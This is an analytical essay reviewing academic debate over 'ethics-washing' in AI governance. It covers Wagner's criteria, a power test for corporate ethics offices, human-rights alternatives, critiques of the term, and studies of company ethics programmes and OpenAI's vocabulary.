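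Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council is a good test case for the criteria. Google announced the council on 26 March 2019 to help it apply its AI principles to hard questions such as facial recognition. The members were unpaid outsiders who would meet four times a year, and Google's developers were free to ignore their recommendations. Google dissolved the council nine days later, after people inside and outside the company objected to its membership. Even without those objections, the council would have had no power over what Google built, although it could arguably have met the oversight criterion and helped with participation.

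### A test of power

In 2025, three researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology used Google's council as their leading example in addressing the question "How can we know if you are serious?" They define ethics-washing as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in ways that sufficiently match it. Metzinger instead defines it by companies' purpose in joining ethical debate, which is to postpone or prevent laws. The researchers don't deny that such motives exist, but outsiders can't observe motives, whereas they can sometimes observe conduct. Under the researchers' definition, a company that means well but doesn't follow through is ethics-washing, while one that behaves badly without advertising its ethics is not.

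They also found little scholarship to build on. As of April 2024, the academic database Web of Science held only 20 English-language documents with the term in the title, abstract or keywords, and 15 of those defined it. Their own definition also lacks a threshold, because they don't say how close a match between words and conduct is "sufficient".

Most of their work concerns one common form of ethics-washing, the ethics office that exists for show. They borrow a theory of power inside organisations from 1971 and conclude that an ethics office has power only if it meets three conditions, each at least to some degree:

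- It copes with uncertainty on behalf of the organisation, for instance by influencing whether to release a system whose effects on users nobody can predict.
- The organisation can't easily replace it, because its staff combine expertise in ethics with enough technical knowledge to work with engineers.
- It is central, meaning that its work connects with that of other units and the main business would suffer quickly if it closed.

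Google's council clearly fails the third condition, because it sat outside the company and its closure disrupted little. To assess other ethics offices, the researchers suggest asking whether the office can refuse to approve a project, whether it has ever done so, and how its budget and staff compare with those of the development teams. They argue that a company that advertises its ethics owes the public a good-faith answer, and that refusing one is evidence, though not proof, of ethics-washing. A weakness of this approach is that it treats detailed, thoughtful answers as good evidence that an office is real, but a competent communications department can produce them too. Records of projects the office blocked would be harder to fake.

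The researchers acknowledge that an organisation with a powerful ethics office may still be ethics-washing, because the office is too small for the job, managers skip its reviews when a deadline is close, or wrongdoers have taken control of it and use it to cover up misconduct.

The two tests therefore miss different problems. A well-designed but powerless advisory panel would pass Wagner's test but fail the power test. An internal office with a veto over every product would pass the power test even if it worked in secret, consulted nobody outside, chose its values to suit the company and gave no thought to human rights. Wagner's criteria cover all of those faults. They can also be applied where there is no office to examine, as with the EU guidelines, which address companies in general.

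Both tests will be useful once the White House accord's auditors are in place. Wagner's list prompts questions about who chose the auditors, what standards they apply and whether anyone outside the company sees their reasons. The Georgia Tech questions concern what happens after a bad report. In Mascellino's summary, the auditor assesses whether the controls are working, and the board committee has to make sure the company fixes any problems. He describes neither as having the power to hold back a model while the company fixes them.

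## How have scholars used and disputed the chapter?

Scholars have often used Wagner's chapter for its vocabulary without discussing its argument. In *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*, Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019) cite it in a footnote to the words "ethics washing", and van Maanen cites it for the general idea.

*Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (Taylor and Dencik, 2020) makes more use of the chapter. It repeats Wagner's point that a company can follow its own ethics statement while breaking the law, along with his DeepMind example. It also cites him when criticizing corporate codes for giving no guidance on what to do if a firm's business model brings law and ethics into conflict, which is close to his sixth criterion. But neither Taylor and Dencik nor van Maanen scores any company against the six criteria. DataEthics.eu does, however, put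 the call for common criteria near the top of its summary.

### Human rights instead of ethics codes

Wagner wanted to stop ethics from displacing rights, while Yeung and colleagues want human rights to supply the content of AI ethics, which they call an "empty vessel" that anyone, including technology companies, can fill. They argue that human rights norms are already internationally recognized and rest on the equal dignity of every person, whereas the principles in most ethics codes seem to have been chosen arbitrarily. Constitutional democracies are also already committed to human rights. Courts and other bodies hear complaints about violations, and engineers can learn from their rulings what a right requires in a concrete case.

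Human rights law also provides a method for settling conflicts between rights, which Molavi Vasse’i found missing from the EU guidelines. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions for listed purposes, such as protecting the rights of others. A restriction must have a basis in law, be necessary in a democratic society and go no further than it needs to. A judge can apply these tests when free expression conflicts with privacy or fair elections. Ethics codes that mention such conflicts give little guidance beyond advice to ask an ethicist.

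Yeung and colleagues accept that self-regulation occasionally works. Their example is the American nuclear industry after the Three Mile Island accident, a "community of shared fate" in which every operator had reason to worry about the others' safety. But technology firms compete for markets where the first entrant can take most of the gains, so they have a strong reason to drop a voluntary standard. Under the system Yeung and colleagues propose, the law would require designers to test AI systems throughout the systems' life and keep traceable records. For high-risk systems, designers would also have to consult the people affected and redesign the system if it threatened rights too seriously. An independent regulator could investigate and impose sanctions, which would fix the weakest item on Wagner's list, since an overseer with no power could satisfy it.

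Amnesty International's *Ethical AI principles won't solve a human rights crisis* (2019) makes a similar argument, using Google as its example. Google's AI principles did not stop it from working on Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Pressure from employees and human rights groups seemed to stop the project, though Amnesty was one of those groups and is partly crediting itself. The episode is evidence against Google's principles, but it doesn't show that human rights law would have worked better, because the pressure was political.

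*Beyond a Human Rights–Based Approach to AI Governance* sets out and rebuts the complaints that human rights are too Western, individualistic, narrow and abstract to be a basis for governing AI. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argued in 2023 that ethics and human rights complement each other and that neither can replace the other. Yeung and colleagues partly agree, since they think human rights would cover many, but not all, of the concerns people now call AI ethics. Relying on human rights also has a practical limit, because they apply to companies mainly through legislation, which a parliament would have to pass.

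### Is Wagner an "ethics basher"?

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, thinks the critics have overreached. She agrees that companies use the word "ethics" to ward off regulation, but she argues that the people who condemn them have started to trivialise moral philosophy itself. She calls this "ethics bashing" and finds at least three misunderstandings behind it:

- Critics see philosophy as a communications strategy, or as a façade for unethical behaviour.
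- They set it against political representation and social organising, as if people had to choose.
- They dismiss it as "ivory tower" theorising about problems that need practical answers.

Bietti sees ethics as a way of inquiring into competing policies without favouring any arrangement in advance. A philosopher can ask whether a company should regulate itself at all, a question the company's own ethics board is unlikely to raise.

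Wagner doesn't commit the third error, since he offers practical advice on doing ethics better. The second also fits him poorly, because he contrasts ethics with law rather than with elections or organising. His remark that ethics was the new industry self-regulation sounds like the first error, but it describes how companies and governments use the word "ethics".

Wagner's six criteria are more open to criticism. Bietti complains that critics reduce ethics to ready-made structures such as boards and stakeholder groups, and his criteria cover little else. They address who took part, who supervises and whether anyone published reasons, but hardly address whether those reasons were good, so a committee could do well on them with terrible moral arguments.

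### Wagner's later position

Wagner has since taken Bietti's side on much of this. In *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, Delacroix and Wagner (2021) cite her and share her view that ethics is an open question about how to live. They still criticise companies, arguing that corporate ethics boards exist for political reasons and succeed if they prevent or reduce regulation. But they think ethics should be the law's "critical best friend", and that critics who defeat ethics-washing still lose something if they keep treating ethics and law as rivals for control.

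Delacroix and Wagner take British medicine as their model. Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors accepts the practice as proper. Critics objected that courts had let medical ethics take over from medical law, an objection very close to Wagner's complaint about technology. Delacroix and Wagner reply that professional ethics can support the law if the profession works out its standards with lay people and has institutions to back them. Until 1995 the General Medical Council's guidance mainly listed misbehaviour that could threaten a doctor's registration. Since then it has set out what good practice requires.

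In computing, they want professional bodies such as the IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery to impose real consequences on members who break the rules, such as expulsion. If these bodies refuse, the state would have to do it. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* shows why the comparison with medicine is shaky: computing lacks the shared aim and the fiduciary duty that hold medical ethics together. Expulsion also means little to a programmer who doesn't need membership to work. Quebec's Bill 29, which Delacroix and Wagner examine, would have brought computing into the licensed profession of engineering. They admit that it would take empirical research to establish whether the medical approach is realistic for data technologies.

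In the 2021 article, Delacroix and Wagner also harshly criticize the final EU guidelines. They think that reducing rights to principles such as fairness and prevention of harm will probably leave them "lost in translation", because engineers find short principles easier to build into software. The guidelines' footnote on the binding force of rights doesn't fully resolve this concern, since an engineer may read only the principles. Delacroix and Wagner add that the European Commission should have left the task to professional bodies.

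Wagner put his position more simply to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he had been trying to get people "to either do human rights and governance" or, if they insisted on ethics, to make it rigorous. He listed most of his criteria and exempted the Montreal Declaration from his criticism.

Delacroix and Wagner also mention a 2016 report by the consultancy Castlebridge that refers to a "new paradigm of ethics washing". If that date is right, Marsden was not the first to use the term, which was in use about two years before his remark of May 2018.

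### Cases and politics instead of principles

Van Maanen accepts that ethics differs from its abuse, but he asks why it was so easily abused. He blames its reliance on principles. He argues that a list of principles soon becomes detached from the problem that prompted it, and that a company can publish one without changing anything. His main example is a paper by Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, who were concerned that there were too many sets of guidelines and responded by analysing six of them and producing another framework.

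His alternative begins with casuistry, a method of settling moral questions by comparing them with similar cases. Casuistry was respectable until the seventeenth century, when Blaise Pascal attacked it as lax. In the 1970s the philosophers Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin worked on an American national commission on research involving human subjects. Its members came from very different backgrounds, yet they could usually agree on what to do about a specific problem, even when they disagreed about which principles justified the answer.

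Van Maanen combines this with the work of the political philosopher Raymond Geuss, and arrives at four questions to ask about a technology:

- Who does what to whom, and for whose benefit?
- When is the right moment to act?
- What makes an action seem legitimate in this setting?
- With whom should one act?

If a critic persuaded Amazon to stop selling a smart speaker because of the environmental damage, Google or another company would take its place, so the critic would achieve little without asking how the whole market works. Van Maanen would also replace guidelines with stories that people can learn from, such as the 2018 walkout by Google employees. He calls this approach politics, partly because he thinks public relations departments will find that label harder to exploit.

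This conflicts directly with Wagner's fourth criterion, which requires a stable list of standards. Van Maanen also thinks Delacroix and Wagner make the relationship between ethics and law too harmonious, and he wants more room for people who simply refuse a technology.

Wagner's diagnosis is plausible but untested. He sets aside research funding and lobbying, either of which might explain more than the popularity of principles does. He does report a controlled study in which ethics guidelines had no effect on software engineers' behaviour, though he isn't sure how widely the result applies. A company could choose flattering cases as easily as flattering principles. A regulator needs general rules, because companies have to know in advance what they may do, so the four questions are better suited to investigating a company than to governing one.

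### The comparison with greenwashing

In 2022, the two business ethicists who credited Wagner with coining "machinewashing" built a model of the practice by analogy with greenwashing. They define it as a strategy of misleading people about the ethics of AI, and they list five ways to do it: words, images, omission, symbolic action and lobbying, which is sometimes covert. Their best idea is to compare companies' spending on AI ethics programmes with their spending on lobbying against stricter AI laws. They did not make this comparison, which would test part of Wagner's thesis.

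They acknowledge that the analogy fails in several places. Anyone can see an oil spill, while a biased algorithm may go unnoticed for years. An inspector can check a product's ingredients or visit a factory, but can hardly assess an algorithm unless the company cooperates. Even then, a software update may change the system after the inspection. An AI system can also mislead people itself, for instance by imitating a human. They saw few watchdogs for AI compared with those for the environment, though this has become less true since enforcement of parts of the EU's AI Act began in August 2026.

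"From Greenwashing to Machinewashing" defines machinewashing as a strategy. The term therefore doesn't cover a code of ethics that is sincere but useless, and anyone who accuses a company of machinewashing has to make a claim about its intentions.

### What companies do with ethics

Taylor and Dencik came closer to observing intentions than most. Between 2014 and 2019 they watched firms and attended industry events, and their projects involved about 200 formal and informal interviews with people who used or managed large data sets. A final set of eight or nine interviews (they give both figures) focused on company ethics. The interviewees, who included civil society leaders and corporate employees, all lived or worked in Europe.

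They found that companies' approaches to ethics varied widely. Some firms treated it as insurance against public panic, and others as a branch of corporate social responsibility. Palantir, a data analytics company, had drawn criticism for its work with US immigration authorities. The co-director of its privacy and civil liberties engineering team said the ethics process helped to recruit people who would otherwise refuse to work there. Asked whether his team or the company's outside advisers could veto a project, he said, "I wouldn't characterise it as an explicit veto." Facebook's ethics review of 2016–17 did not cover the company's labour practices.

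DeepMind's health business did much better. Its outside reviewers signed no confidentiality agreements, could hire their own researchers, and publicly questioned whether DeepMind Health could keep Google's parent company from using patient data for profit. The panel was disbanded in 2018, but its work complicates Wagner's argument because his only corporate example of empty ethics came from another part of DeepMind.

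The evidence about avoiding regulation comes mostly from critics. Javier Ruiz of the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, said that much of the debate was "really about how do we avoid regulation", and Metzinger said the same of industry's motives. Taylor and Dencik also noticed that guidelines tend to appear when a firm's reputation is suffering and regulators might step in. This timing fits Wagner's thesis, but a company that sincerely wanted to improve after a scandal would publish its guidelines then too. The interviews are good evidence of mixed motives and of some conduct, such as the missing veto at Palantir. They don't show that ethics programmes affected regulation, because nobody traced a law that one had delayed.

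*Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, from January 2026, is a study of language. The researchers collected 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, and only 16 of them (3.8%) contained any form of the word "ethics". The share was higher in OpenAI's research publications, at 31 of 180 (17.2%). This table gives the number of mentions in the web articles for selected years:

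| Term | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |

These are raw counts, so they would also rise if OpenAI published more. Even so, the gap between the terms is very large. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 used the word "ethics" in the text. The web article that used the word most often announced a new chief compliance officer, whose former job title at Uber included it.

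The researchers conclude that they found significant ethics-washing, but their counts can't support that, because they show that OpenAI hardly mentions ethics. Their better argument is that talk of "safety" now reassures people and steers attention towards technical risks and away from questions of justice. They may be right, but "safety" is also the ordinary name for much engineering work. To find out whether it is a cover, someone would have to compare OpenAI's statements with its conduct, which the researchers leave to others. The counts don't measure motive or any effect on regulation. They do show that anyone who looks for ethics-washing by searching for "ethics" could miss most of what an AI company says about its good intentions. The White House accord of 2026 is also mainly about safety.

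### Funded ethicists and "us-washing"

Some recent writers apply the term "ethics-washing" to universities. In *When There's no Fun in Funding*, Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues discuss companies and research projects that recruit academics to make themselves look ethical. In one example, based on a real case, a law professor declines to be the ethics adviser to a surveillance project because it conflicts with legal norms and human rights. She later discovers that the application named her anyway and that the project was funded. She complains to the funding agency and gets no reply. In another example, a doctoral student joins a project on government use of AI, where his colleagues challenge or ignore his recommendations.

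Paula Boddington, who has written a book on AI ethics, replied in the comments with her own story. Almost twenty years earlier, she had taken a job as the ethicist on an EU-funded genomics project and found basically nothing for her to do. She believed the job existed to improve the project's chances of funding.

Herzog and colleagues, including van Maanen and Linnet Taylor, think it is a mistake to leave the problem to individual researchers. A company may sponsor a professorship because it expects trouble later, and the person who takes the job can't know that. University managers have little reason to turn the money down. Herzog and colleagues therefore want academics to agree on common limits, so that anyone who refuses a dubious project can trust colleagues to refuse it too.

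This stretches the term far beyond Wagner's use, since it can apply even when no law is in prospect. It also makes the term harder to define. Herzog and colleagues at one point define ethics-washing as the purposeful use of a research collaboration to divert attention from a sponsor's problem, but they also want it to cover long-term sponsorship with no particular target. Purpose is harder to find in the second case, where the money may just make some questions more attractive than others.

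Harcourt, a philosopher at Oxford, rejects ethics-washing, which he compared in March 2026 to "getting a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor". But he also worries that people can use criticism of AI to flatter themselves, which he calls "us-washing". Years ago he noticed a sign taped to the back of a station cash register, telling staff to smile when they gave change. He thinks people who had already reduced a smile to a way to satisfy customers should not be surprised by chatbots that offer sympathy on command. He also blames consumers, because they want what the machines provide.

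Harcourt's warning applies to people who treat AI as an outside evil. It has less force against Wagner, who blamed particular people, namely executives who talked about ethics and officials who put off making law. Saying "we" can also hide differences in responsibility. A job applicant rejected by a hiring program may well enjoy talking to chatbots, but she did not design the program and had no say in whether the law would protect her from it.
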